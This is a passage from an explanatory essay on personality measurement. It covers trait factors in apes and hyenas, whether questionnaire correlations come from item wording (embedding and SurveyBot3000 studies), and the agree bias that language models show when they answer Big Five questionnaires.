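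Word meanings may also change with the species. King and Figueredo used this idea to explain why "lazy" belonged to a different factor in their chimpanzees than in humans. A lazy person avoids work and neglects duties, but a chimpanzee has neither, so the raters probably took the word to mean inactive. This explanation is plausible, and it weakens the argument from species, because similarity in meaning could produce different factors for the two species if "lazy" is close to "irresponsible" for a person and to "inactive" for a chimpanzee. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how similar two words are when both describe a chimpanzee, and again when both describe an orangutan.

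Some differences between species may be due to chance, since factors can also differ between two groups of the same species. King, Weiss and Kay Farmer compared 74 zoo chimpanzees with 43 in a sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo. Dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness appeared in both groups, but neuroticism and openness did not appear clearly in the sanctuary. Weiss attributes this to the questionnaire having only three items for neuroticism and two for openness. Conscientiousness is stronger evidence of a difference between species, because it appeared in both groups of chimpanzees but not as a separate factor in orangutans. However, Weiss and his co-workers suspected that the items, which were mostly about social life, did not suit a species that lives largely alone.

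In 2026, researchers disputed how consistent the chimpanzee factors are. Michael Minkov compared studies by counting how many items belonged to the same factor in each. He found little overlap between apes and humans, or between studies of chimpanzees, and concluded that the Big Five does not describe great apes. In his reply, Weiss points out that Minkov left out four chimpanzee studies. Minkov reported no overlap for "bullying", but Weiss counts four to six of seven studies in agreement, depending on how one treats two of them.

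Weiss also objects to assigning each item to one factor, because many traits relate to several. He prefers to rotate the factors from one study until they match those from another as closely as possible, and then calculate a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the two patterns are proportional. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more indicate equality. In three studies that compared chimpanzees with King and Figueredo's original group, "aggressive" scored 0.96 or 0.97, and "bullying" scored between 0.89 and 0.98. Rotating for the best match raises the coefficients somewhat, but values this high suggest that the dominance factor is not a chance result in one sample.

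If raters had simply projected the human pattern onto apes, the ape factors would look like the human ones. The less they do, the less likely this kind of projection is. The low overlap Minkov reports between apes and humans would therefore help Weiss against critics who suspect anthropomorphism. But low overlap among the chimpanzee studies would weaken his case, because the factors would then depend on which chimpanzees and raters a researcher happened to choose.

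Other species provide similar evidence. *Personality in Bonobos* reports six factors in 154 captive bonobos, which Weiss and his co-workers named assertiveness, conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness, attentiveness and extraversion. The similarity between these factors and those of chimpanzees was only fair. But Weiss also notes a fairly pronounced difference between the factors of zoo and wild bonobos. A single set of beliefs about bonobos cannot explain that difference, though different raters or living conditions might. In several macaque species, the arrangement of traits related to aggression and social skill depended on how despotic or tolerant the species is. Chance is an unlikely explanation because researchers can predict this pattern. However, people who work with macaques usually know which species have a reputation for despotism, so their beliefs might also explain it.

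The reverse comparison uses different questionnaires for the same species. Uher and Visalberghi built their capuchin questionnaire from observed behavior instead of human trait words. Weiss notes that it produced five factors remarkably similar to those from a separate group of capuchins, whose raters had used a questionnaire descended from King's. The wording of one questionnaire is therefore unlikely to determine the factors. Shared beliefs about capuchins could still explain the similarity, because raters would hold those beliefs whichever questionnaire they used.

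Keepers who know both chimpanzees and orangutans could help settle the question. Before the keepers rated any individual, researchers could ask them which traits go together in a typical chimpanzee and which in a typical orangutan. If their answers differed between the species in the same way as the factors do, their beliefs alone would be enough to produce the difference in factors. If their answers were the same for both species but the factors differed, the difference would have to come from something else, most likely the animals.

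### The ape questionnaire applied to humans

Weiss later added six adjectives to the orangutan questionnaire, bringing it to 54 items, and renamed it the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire. He then gave it to humans, alongside established measures of human personality. *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny* examines where dominance fits among the five human factors. One possibility is that it corresponds to emotional stability, because in many primates the animals raters call dominant are also the ones they call fearless.

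Weiss reports that ten items formed a factor in humans, both when people rated themselves and when others rated them. This factor agreed well with conscientiousness on the established measures. Seven of the ten items also belong to conscientiousness in chimpanzees.

| Items | Conscientiousness in humans | Conscientiousness in chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shared items | Yes | Yes |
| "Dependent/follower", "lazy", "decisive" | Yes | No |
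| "Predictable", "impulsive", "defiant", "irritable", "jealous" | No | Yes |
| "Unperceptive" | Only weakly | Yes |

Of the 16 items that belong to the factor in at least one species, fewer than half clearly belong to it in both. This comparison is better controlled than the one between orangutans and the original chimpanzees because the questionnaire is the same. "Jealous" goes with conscientiousness in chimpanzees but with some other factor in humans, which would not happen if the ratings reflected only fixed similarities between words. Raters also could not have produced the chimpanzee pattern by copying the human one.

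The seven shared items are harder to interpret because they may reflect either a dimension of behavior common to both species or the raters' understanding of closely related words, which would be much the same whichever species they rated. The nine other items could also reflect beliefs about chimpanzees rather than chimpanzee behavior. People probably picture a badly behaved chimpanzee as impulsive, defiant and irritable, but they might associate a person who lacks conscientiousness with missed deadlines and unpaid bills.

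Dominance provides similar evidence. In the chapter, Weiss notes that nonhuman primates have factors related to success in competition that researchers have not identified in humans. If raters had been thinking of people, dominance would hardly have been the largest factor in their ratings of chimpanzees. But chimpanzees are well known for their struggles over rank, so a general belief that rank matters in chimpanzees could again have contributed to the ratings.

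### What made a hyena "curious"?

In *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)* (Gosling, 1998), raters' private impressions may have shaped a factor. Four observers rated 34 captive hyenas at the University of California, Berkeley, on 44 traits. They had known the animals for an average of 6.3 years. Three had helped define each trait in terms of hyena behavior, and all four had practiced on two dogs they knew.

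The observers generally agreed well. The median reliability of their average scores was 0.71, and the highest was 0.90, for "aggressive". Five factors accounted for 77% of the variance: assertiveness, excitability, agreeableness toward humans, sociability and curiosity. Gosling checked whether these factors merely reflected something else that observers knew about the animals. Assertiveness correlated at 0.84 with dominance rank, but the other four were almost unrelated to rank, and neither age nor sex nor appearance could explain the overall structure.

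The observers, however, hardly agreed about which hyenas were curious. The reliability of "curious" was only 0.05, yet its loading on the curiosity factor (its correlation with the factor) was 0.61. If the observers' errors are unrelated to the factor, a trait's loading should not exceed the square root of its reliability. The table compares this limit with the actual loadings for five of the traits that Gosling assigned to curiosity.

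| Trait | Reliability | Limit (√reliability) | Loading on curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Impulsive | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Curious | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Imaginative | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Playful | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The three traits with the highest loadings are all above the limit. One explanation is that each observer had private impressions of particular hyenas and applied them to several similar words. An observer who thought one hyena especially curious would also have called it exploratory, whatever the others thought. The example of the two raters whose deviations correlated at 1.0 shows the same pattern. Averaging four observers' ratings reduces such impressions but does not eliminate them, and they can dominate the average if the observers agree about little. Gosling did not draw this conclusion himself; it is an inference from the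 figures he published.

He attributes the low reliabilities to restricted range. Scores varied little on the few traits on which observers disagreed. If all hyenas are about equally curious, observers have almost no real differences to agree about, and small errors can make their rankings inconsistent. This is a reasonable explanation for the 0.05 reliability, but it does not explain why "curious" went together with "exploratory" and "impulsive". If the hyenas differed so little, most of the remaining variation came from the observers, and their private impressions would have had more influence on the factor.

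Two statistical points make the inference less certain. With only 34 hyenas, the reliability of "curious" is a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.45. The limit would then be about 0.67, above the actual loading. Gosling also used principal components analysis, which calculates each dimension partly from the same traits that are then correlated with it, and this raises the loadings somewhat.

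Raters also agree little about curiosity in chimpanzees. In *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, Weiss (2017) reports that a single rater's score for "curious" had a reliability of 0.12 in one wild community and 0.15 in another. For one of Gosling's hyena observers, the reliability was about 0.01. Scores at Gombe for "dominant", which is easier to observe, had reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.42.

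Weiss nevertheless keeps any item with a reliability above zero. In his chapter, he argues that low agreement may simply mean that a trait is rarely visible, and that random error is unlikely to fit into a factor in a meaningful way. The hyena results suggest caution, because "curious" fitted sensibly into the factor alongside "exploratory" even though the observers barely agreed about it. Disagreement is not always random, and if each observer associates the same words with each other, it can produce a factor that makes sense.

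Researchers could check whether this happened in the original hyena ratings by correlating one observer's scores for "curious" with a different observer's scores for "exploratory", as Chang and co-workers did with human informants. A correlation near zero would suggest that the link between the two traits came from each observer's private impressions.

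## Predicting human questionnaire correlations from item wording

Personality questionnaires usually ask people to rate statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". Shweder and D'Andrade needed people to judge how similar words were to build their meaning matrices. Researchers can now estimate similarity in meaning with software and test how well those estimates predict the correlations among people's answers. If software can predict which items will correlate before anyone answers them, much of a questionnaire's structure might come from its wording.

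### Turning sentences into numbers

The software represents each item by an embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings rely on an idea linguists proposed in the 1950s, that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A program processes a large collection of text and assigns similar lists to words or sentences with similar uses. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, used a model that gives every sentence 4,096 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

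| Item | Invented embedding |
|---|---|
| "I talk to many people at parties" | (2, 2, 1) |
| "I am the life of the party" | (2, 1, 2) |
| "I leave my desk in a mess" | (1, −2, 2) |

If we draw each embedding as an arrow from the origin, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how close they are. We calculate it by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the two arrows' lengths. Each arrow has a length of √(2² + 2² + 1²), or 3. For the two party items, the products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 3), or 0.89. For the first party item and the desk item, the products add up to 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0.

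The cosines for all pairs of items form a table like a correlation matrix. Researchers can compare this table with the correlations in human answers or extract factors from it directly.

### Opposites with similar embeddings

Real embeddings are harder to interpret because nearly all sentences share some features. Suppose these features add 4 to the first number of every embedding in the example. The cosine between the two party items rises to 0.98, but the cosine between the first party item and the desk item also rises, from 0 to 0.76, although their contents are unrelated. Cosines between real embeddings therefore rarely fall below zero, whereas correlations between human answers often do.

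This causes trouble with reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers the trait score. People who call themselves the life of the party tend to disagree with "I keep in the background", but the two statements concern the same topic and appear in similar contexts. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan report that a widely used model gave this pair a cosine of 0.35, slightly higher than the 0.32 it gave "I am the life of the party" and "I make friends easily". In a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, Yanitski and Westbury found that opposite items from the same trait were about as similar as items from different traits (0.58 and 0.57).

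Yanitski and Westbury found that multiplying the embedding of every reverse-keyed item by −1 did not improve the match with people's unadjusted answers. The multiplication reverses the features common to all sentences along with the item's content, so it can produce false predictions. For example, the desk item is reverse-keyed for conscientiousness, so its cosine with the first party item would change from 0.76 to −0.76, and a researcher would predict a strong negative correlation between two unrelated habits. Other researchers subtract the average embedding of all the items, train a model on contradictory sentences, or reword the reverse-keyed items.

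Many studies avoid the problem by ignoring the signs of the human correlations, so −0.60 counts the same as 0.60. A good result then shows that the software can identify related items, but not that it can predict whether people who agree with one will agree or disagree with the other.

### The semantic theory of survey response

The modern form of D'Andrade and Shweder's claim comes from management research. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) proposed a semantic theory of survey response, which holds that similarity in meaning between survey items largely determines how their answers correlate. Nobody can tell in advance whether an employee will agree with "I like to work here", but one who does will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job", much as someone who accepts that today is Monday will accept that tomorrow is Tuesday.

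D'Andrade and Shweder thought that raters use the meanings of words to fill in what they have forgotten. In the newer theory, nobody has to forget anything; respondents only have to understand the items and answer consistently. The theory also does not predict how high people's scores will be, as *Culture Blind Leadership Research* emphasizes. An algorithm could predict every correlation in a survey perfectly without showing which employees like their jobs.

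Arnulf and colleagues measured the similarity of questionnaire items with two kinds of software. One, latent semantic analysis, represents words by the texts they occur in, which here were newspapers, business magazines and press releases. It gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80, although they have no words in common. The other used WordNet, a database of relations between words recorded by linguists. The researchers then tested how much of the variation in human questionnaire correlations these similarities explained in four Norwegian samples.

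| Respondents | Subject of the questionnaire | Explained by wording | With scale membership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 employees of a financial company | Their supervisor's leadership | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 255 employees of a research agency | Leadership, motivation, work outcomes | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 981 members of the armed forces | Leadership, commitment, work outcomes | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 5,332 business students | The Big Five | 0.004 | Not given |

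The result for the financial company amounts to a correlation of 0.89 (√0.79) between predicted and observed values. That is higher than the average correlation of 0.75 between meaning and memory ratings in Shweder and D'Andrade's review. These employees rated someone else, as in the earlier studies.

However, the similarities alone did not produce this result. About 27% of the item pairs in the leadership questionnaire correlated negatively, and neither program could reliably detect which ones. Arnulf and colleagues therefore used leadership theory and made the similarity negative wherever an item about passive or absent leadership was paired with an item about another kind of leadership or its results. This rule correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative correlations.

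The signs alone could explain much of the variation in the correlations. Suppose, as an invented example, that three quarters of the correlations vary around 0.40 and one quarter around −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. Knowing only which group a pair of items belongs to would then explain 78% of the variation. The article does not report how well similarity predicted the correlations without the added signs. A critic could reasonably say that the theorists supplied much of the successful prediction. Their defenders could answer that the signs are part of the meaning too, because anyone who understands the items knows that an absent leader is the opposite of an effective one.

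The last column of the table is weaker evidence, because the regression used information about which scale each item belonged to. When a regression has a separate term for each pair of scales, its predicted averages for those pairs will always match the human averages exactly, whatever the items mean. Arnulf and colleagues present this match as a striking result.

In the research agency, employees who rated their leaders as more inspiring also reported more effort at work, and their motivation seemed to explain why. Arnulf and colleagues found that similarities in meaning between the questionnaire items fitted the same pattern. If the theory is right, management researchers could mistake relations between words for a discovery about how leaders affect employees.

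Arnulf and colleagues expected the theory to fail for the Big Five, because personality test writers often choose items about many kinds of behavior and avoid near-synonyms. But the failure was partly due to the software. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, compared items from the same Big Five questionnaire with items about personality problems, using answers from 502 German speakers. They ignored signs and worked with averages for pairs of scales, which makes prediction easier. Similarity explained between 0.2% and 49% of the variation, depending on the program and whether it read the items in German or English.

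So no single figure can show how much meaning explains. Even with the same language model and the same people's answers to the English items, a program that read both items together explained 0.9%, while one that embedded them separately explained 49%.

Arnulf and his co-workers have stated the theory more strongly in some places than in others. In *The failing measurement of attitudes* (2018), they describe answers as a mixture of people's attitudes and the semantic structure of the survey. *Respondent Robotics* (2018) calls semantics the "prime source" of correlated answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that they later claimed semantic similarity could predict response patterns with 80 to 90% accuracy. Wording alone explained less than that in all of the 2014 samples. The 2026 review also mentions a survey about automated vehicles in which answers generated from embeddings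 accounted for only 40% of the correlations among human answers.

### SurveyBot3000

In 2025, Hommel and Arslan trained a model, SurveyBot3000, specifically to predict correlations in human answers. They started with a general sentence-embedding model and first trained it to recognize contradictions, using about 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labeled. For example, "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" originally had a cosine of 0.46. Because the sentences contradict each other, the training target was −0.46.

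They then trained the model on 74,339 correlations between items in earlier surveys. The original model gave too much weight to incidental words. It scored "I often feel blue" as almost equally similar to "I feel that my life lacks direction" (0.28) and "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (0.26), apparently because of the repeated "often".

Hommel and Arslan tested SurveyBot3000 on items that were absent from its training data. The pilot used 87,153 pairs of items from an existing study. For the main test, they chose 246 items on topics such as personality, work and mental health, and uploaded the predicted item correlations before collecting answers. The table shows how closely predictions matched human results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A scale's reliability here means how consistently people answer its items.

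| Quantity predicted | Pilot | Preregistered test | Original model in the preregistered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Reliabilities of scales | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Correlations between scales | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The pilot correlation between predicted and actual reliabilities is 0.89 in the results but 0.86 in the preregistered hypothesis. The correlations for reliabilities are also higher because Hommel and Arslan added 200 scales of randomly chosen items. The reliabilities of such scales vary widely, which makes it easier to tell good scales from bad ones. For the 57 real scales in the preregistered test, the correlation was 0.64.

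Correlations between scales are easier to predict than correlations between items because errors about individual items partly cancel out. Accuracy also varies by subject. Predictions for pairs of items correlated with the human results at 0.75 in occupational psychology but only 0.34 in social attitudes.

Hommel and Arslan had planned stricter rules for excluding careless respondents, but those would have left only 136 of 470 people, so they loosened the rules and kept 387. Accuracy for the item correlations hardly changed, staying between 0.57 and 0.59 under different rules.

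Opposites remained a problem even after the training on contradictions. When SurveyBot3000 predicted a positive correlation between two items, the human correlation was negative 19% of the time. Hommel and Arslan estimate that having a person correct the signs would raise the accuracy for item correlations from 0.57 to 0.68, before adjustment for sampling error.

They describe the predictions for scales as based on "nothing but semantic information contained in the items". A user supplies only text, but the model was trained on tens of thousands of correlations between human answers, so it can predict that two answers go together even if the items mean quite different things. For example, if people in the earlier surveys who slept badly also reported headaches, training would move items about sleep and headaches closer together in the model. Testing on new items shows that the model had not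 simply memorized the correct correlations, but it may still have learned general facts about which answers people give together.

Hommel and Arslan defend their wording by broadly defining "semantic" to include every pattern in the contexts of words. Under that definition, the success of SurveyBot3000 cannot show that meaning in the ordinary sense determines people's answers. The original model's predictions accounted for about 11% of the variation in item correlations (0.33²), compared with 35% (0.59²) after training. Some of the improvement came from the training on contradictions, which used no questionnaire answers. The same caution applies to a model by Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) explains that they trained it on 200,000 item pairs and their correlations.

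### Predictions without training on answers

Studies that use general embedding models are a better test of the semantic claim. In *Semantic analysis of test items through large language model embeddings*, Milano, Luongo and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings of the items in four personality tests with the factors in human answers and found moderate to high correlations. Yanitski and Westbury report that, on average, more than 70% of the items written for the same trait belonged mainly to the same dimension of the embeddings.

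*Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* (Ravenda, Preti and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on two questionnaires. One has 42 items on depression, anxiety and stress, answered by 39,775 people. The other has 50 Big Five items, answered by about a million. For each item, the researchers checked whether the item most strongly correlated with it was among the three closest to it in meaning, as measured by the model. This was true for 95% of the depression, anxiety and stress items and 82% of the Big Five items with one of the best models. Choosing three items at random would include the most correlated one about 7% and 6% of the time.

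Some of this success is unsurprising, because many of the items nearly repeat each other. For the Big Five result, Ravenda and colleagues calculated the correlation between similarity and answers separately within each factor and then averaged the results. They therefore did not test the hardest part of the task, which is whether embeddings can distinguish one factor from another, such as extraversion from agreeableness. Like Kainz and colleagues, they ignored signs.

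Yanitski and Westbury kept the signs and used all pairs of items in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, with 874,434 respondents. The matrix correlation was 0.46. They also extracted five factors from the embeddings, which matched the human factors best for openness (congruence of 0.92) and worst for agreeableness (0.52). Two of the embedding factors mixed extraversion with agreeableness, perhaps because items for both traits describe warmth and sociability.

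A language model can also judge similarity directly. Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, asked GPT-4 to score pairs of items from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical in meaning). They compared the scores with human correlations among eight scales, such as positive mood and general distress. The match was 0.41 using the mean score for each pair of scales and 0.73 using the median. This result is hard to rely on because it depends so much on that choice and because eight scales form only 28 pairs.

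| Source of the similarities | Human answers compared | Signs kept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models (Ravenda and colleagues) | Depression, anxiety and stress | No | 0.77 |
| Best of ten models (Ravenda and colleagues) | Big Five, within each factor | No | 0.69 |
| Worst of ten models (Ravenda and colleagues) | Big Five, within each factor | No | 0.20 |
| One embedding model (Yanitski and Westbury) | Big Five, all pairs | Yes | 0.46 |
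| Model before training (Hommel and Arslan) | 246 items from many areas | Yes | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 (Hamada and colleagues) | Eight scales | Yes | 0.41 or 0.73 |

Meaning evidently predicts correlations to some extent in all these cases, but the highest figures come from the easier comparisons. It also misses some correlations. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms by Kojima and co-workers, in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings. This is plausibly because the symptoms occur in the same people, even though the words for them differ in meaning. If wording were the only source of correlated answers, this factor should not exist.

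*Identifying Semantic Similarity for UX Items from Established Questionnaires Using ChatGPT-4* (2024) notes that items about using software can also correlate substantially even when they have little similarity in meaning. For example, people who find a program attractive may rate it as easy to use. But they may do so because they like the program overall, so a correlation that can't be predicted from the items' meaning doesn't necessarily reflect the properties of the thing being rated.

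### Two explanations for a successful prediction

Even a prediction from meaning alone would have two possible explanations. The wording may shape the answers, which is the semantic theory, or language may reflect real regularities in behavior. If sociable people really tend to be cheerful, writers will often describe the same person as both, and a program that processes their texts will give the two words similar embeddings. People who answer a questionnaire accurately will then produce the predicted correlation, even though the wording did not cause it.

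An invented example shows why comparing the meaning of questionnaire items with people's answers cannot establish whether trait ratings reflect behavior or the meaning of words. It gives the matrix correlations that each explanation could produce if it alone accounted for the ratings.

| Matrices compared | Wording shapes answers | Language records behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and answers | 0.49 | 0.49 |
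| Meaning and behavior | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Behavior and answers | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Meaning and answers, behavior held constant | 0.49 | 0.00 |

In the right-hand column, behavior influences both the language and the answers, so meaning and answers correlate at 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49, the same as in the other column. The columns differ only in the rows that include behavior, and the embedding studies described here did not record behavior. Yanitski and Westbury call the structure of people's answers "behavioral", but the behavior they refer to is answering the questionnaire. They report a warning by Jana Uher, who criticized ratings in the capuchin study, that researchers cannot learn from language models alone how answers relate to what the items describe.

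Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, favors the first explanation and argues that many scales measure linguistic associations that psychologists mistake for psychological traits. Liu suggests treating a scale as suspect if a language model can reproduce at least 80% of the variation in responses, but calls this threshold provisional. Liu also says the 2014 study reproduced the distribution of people's answers, but Arnulf and colleagues predicted the correlations among those answers. To support the argument about scales, Liu cites research on a questionnaire about avoiding unpleasant feelings. Its scores correlate strongly with other self-reports of distress but only modestly with behavioral measures of avoidance. This is a good reason to doubt what the scores mean, but it does not show that similar wording caused the correlations between the items.

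Even if wording shapes the answers, they can still be accurate. The two party items in the first example partly cover the same conduct, so accurate respondents will answer them similarly, just as accurate raters give similar scores for "punctual" and "reliable".

Embeddings may also reflect more than meaning or behavior. Hommel and Arslan warn that language models have probably processed published questionnaires, in which items for the same trait often appear together. Texts can also contain their writers' false beliefs. If novelists often make red-haired characters hot-tempered, a program will connect the two whether or not the connection is real. In *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018) found that text from the business press best explained answers about leadership, press releases best explained answers about organizational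 results, and ordinary newspapers best explained answers about motivation. Embeddings thus partly reflect how the writers of the texts talk about a subject.

### Data that could separate the explanations

In the most direct test, researchers would record how often several hundred people talk to strangers, tell jokes or arrive late, and have the same people answer questionnaire items about these acts. If the items' similarity in meaning still predicted the correlations among answers after controlling for the correlations among the recorded behaviors, wording would probably have its own influence. The acts should not overlap, because shared content would make the behavior records correlate too.

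The behavior records would also have to be reliable. Suppose that language reflects behavior and wording has no influence, as in the right-hand column of the example, but the behavior matrix has a reliability of only 0.50. Its correlations with meaning and answers would each fall from 0.70 to about 0.49. Holding the matrix constant would then leave a correlation of about 0.32 between meaning and answers, which a researcher could easily mistake for an effect of wording.

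An experiment could instead vary the wording by randomly giving some people two items with similar wording and others two items about the same acts in less similar words. Random assignment makes the groups' actual behavior alike on average, so if the answers correlated more strongly in the first group, the difference would come from the wording. However, it is difficult to reword an item without changing which acts it covers. Yanitski and Westbury mention that Jung and Seo, who reworded reverse-keyed items in positive form, acknowledged that this might have changed the items' meaning.

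Researchers could also choose some pairs of acts that are close in meaning but unrelated in coded behavior, and others that are far apart in meaning but occur in the same people, as insomnia and physical symptoms seem to. The two explanations predict opposite results for these pairs. With ordinary questionnaires they often predict the same result, as they would for the 21 pairs of behaviors for which Semin and Krahé's students matched observed correlations by judging meaning alone.

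As a simpler precaution, Arnulf and colleagues recommend calculating the correlations that meaning predicts and counting only departures from them as empirical findings. This makes sense if wording produced the predicted correlations. If language instead records real regularities in behavior, the procedure would discard the best-established ones, because people have had the most opportunity to put those into words.

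## Correlations in language models' questionnaire answers

The embedding studies tried to predict how people's answers correlate, but language models can also answer the questionnaires themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether their answers follow the meanings of the items even more closely than people's answers do, as one might expect because models learn about people mainly from text. Models given a description of a character to play often answer by meaning, but when researchers compare different models without assigning characters, the models differ mostly in which end of the answer scale they tend to choose.

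### What counts as a respondent

Calculating a correlation between two items requires many respondents, and it is unclear what counts as a respondent when studying language models. Some researchers use different models as respondents. Others give one model many characters to play (persona prompting) or run it many times. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether a model is more like one individual or like a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. They note that earlier studies had treated models both ways.

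The choice can reverse a result. In this invented example, three models each answer as three characters. Each cell gives the score for "I am talkative", then the score for "I am quiet".

| Character | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 5, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Average | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Shy | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Average of the three | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The two items correlate at −1 across the characters played by any one model, as opposites should. They correlate at 1 across the three models' averages, because model A gives both items higher scores than model C does, and at 0 across all nine pairs of answers. A researcher could therefore report that these models handle opposites perfectly or not at all, depending on the respondents compared.

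A model calculates a probability for each possible answer and then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable answer. Suppose researchers repeat a questionnaire with the same model, asking each item in a new conversation with the same prompt and temperature. The random picks are then independent, so the answers will not correlate across runs, however well the model handles the items. Correlations can appear only if something connects the answers within a run, such as a temperature that changes from run to run or a conversation that contains the earlier answers.

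When a model answers every item in one conversation, it processes its earlier answers with each new item. After giving 5 to "I am talkative", it can give 1 to "I am quiet" to be consistent. It can also start repeating the same number. People usually answer a questionnaire in one sitting, and the semantic theory of survey response assumes that they use this opportunity to be consistent. If researchers ask the model each item separately, any consistency has to come from its training or from the character in the prompt, so consistent answers are stronger evidence of a stable source. Inconsistent answers are weaker evidence against the semantic theory in this case, because the model had no opportunity to use its earlier answers.

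### What should follow if answers track meaning

If a character's talkativeness influences the answers to two items, those answers will correlate, as accurate ratings of "punctual" and "reliable" do. The correlation will be negative if one of the items is reverse-keyed, and zero if one concerns something unrelated. So if answers track meaning, and if the respondents differ from each other, researchers should find that:

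- the answers to two items correlate more strongly, the more similar the items are in meaning;
- forward-keyed items correlate negatively with reverse-keyed items for the same trait;
- the items written for each trait form a factor.

The factors are the least certain of these, because items for different traits can also be close in meaning. According to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), the average cosine similarity between item embeddings in established questionnaires is only 0.07 to 0.15 higher within a construct than between constructs. A respondent who answered only from the meaning of the items might therefore merge two similar traits.

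Opposite items are a stricter test, since anyone who understands "talkative" and "quiet" can tell that they conflict. But they test only for understanding of the words. A model that matched texts by topic, as embeddings often do, could give opposites similar answers.

### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr and his co-workers gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to Llama-2-70b-chat and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured what they call agree bias by reversing the scores of the reverse-keyed items and subtracting their average from the average of the forward-keyed items. A consistent respondent has a bias of about 0. A respondent who gives 4 to every item on a five-point scale averages 4 on the forward-keyed items and, after reversal, 6 − 4 = 2 on the reverse-keyed items, for a bias of 2.

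The average bias among about a million people was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, and GPT-4 scored 0.6. GPT-4's bias exceeded that of 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. These models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. This result concerns the level of the answers, but a response style creates correlations only when respondents differ in it, so researchers also need to know how much this bias varies between models.

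Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured these differences in 56 models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary. They treated each model as one respondent, gave it no character to play, and asked each of 300 Big Five items in a new conversation at temperature zero. For each trait, they then separately averaged each model's answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before reversing any scores. The table gives the correlation between the two averages.

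| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | −0.82 |

People who agree more with "I worry about things" agree less with "I keep my cool", but language models that agree more with one kind of statement tend to agree more with the other kind.

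Let θ be a respondent's trait level on the five-point scale and *b* their general bias toward high or low numbers. The forward-keyed answers average θ + *b*, and the reverse-keyed answers average 6 − θ + *b*. Differences in θ move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in *b* move them in the same direction. Their covariance is the variance of *b* minus the variance of θ, so a positive correlation means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. If the correlation is *r*, the share of the differences between respondents due to bias is (1 + *r*) / 2. For neuroticism, this share is 84% for the models and 9% for the people. Across the five traits, it is 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for the people.

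Several checks support the result. Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models can mishandle, but using only items without negation hardly changed the result. Some models leaned toward the low end of the scale, so the bias was not simply a habit of agreeing.

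The share of bias depends on how much the models differ in the trait, so it can be high even when models don't contradict themselves. Suppose that their levels of neuroticism average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that their biases have a standard deviation of 0.4. Bias then accounts for 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%, of the differences. But a model with average neuroticism and a bias of 0.4 would still answer coherently, giving an average of 2.4 to worried statements and 4.4 to calm ones. If companies train their models toward the same calm and helpful manner, the models may differ little in the trait.

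Meyer and colleagues found that most of the 56 models were not that coherent. They clustered near the midpoint of each trait, so they separated opposite statements only weakly. The proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2, did better. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias declined only slightly with size. The 81–90% figure comes from a panel of mostly small and medium-sized models, so it may overstate the problem in the most capable ones.

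### Similar items that correlate for the wrong reason

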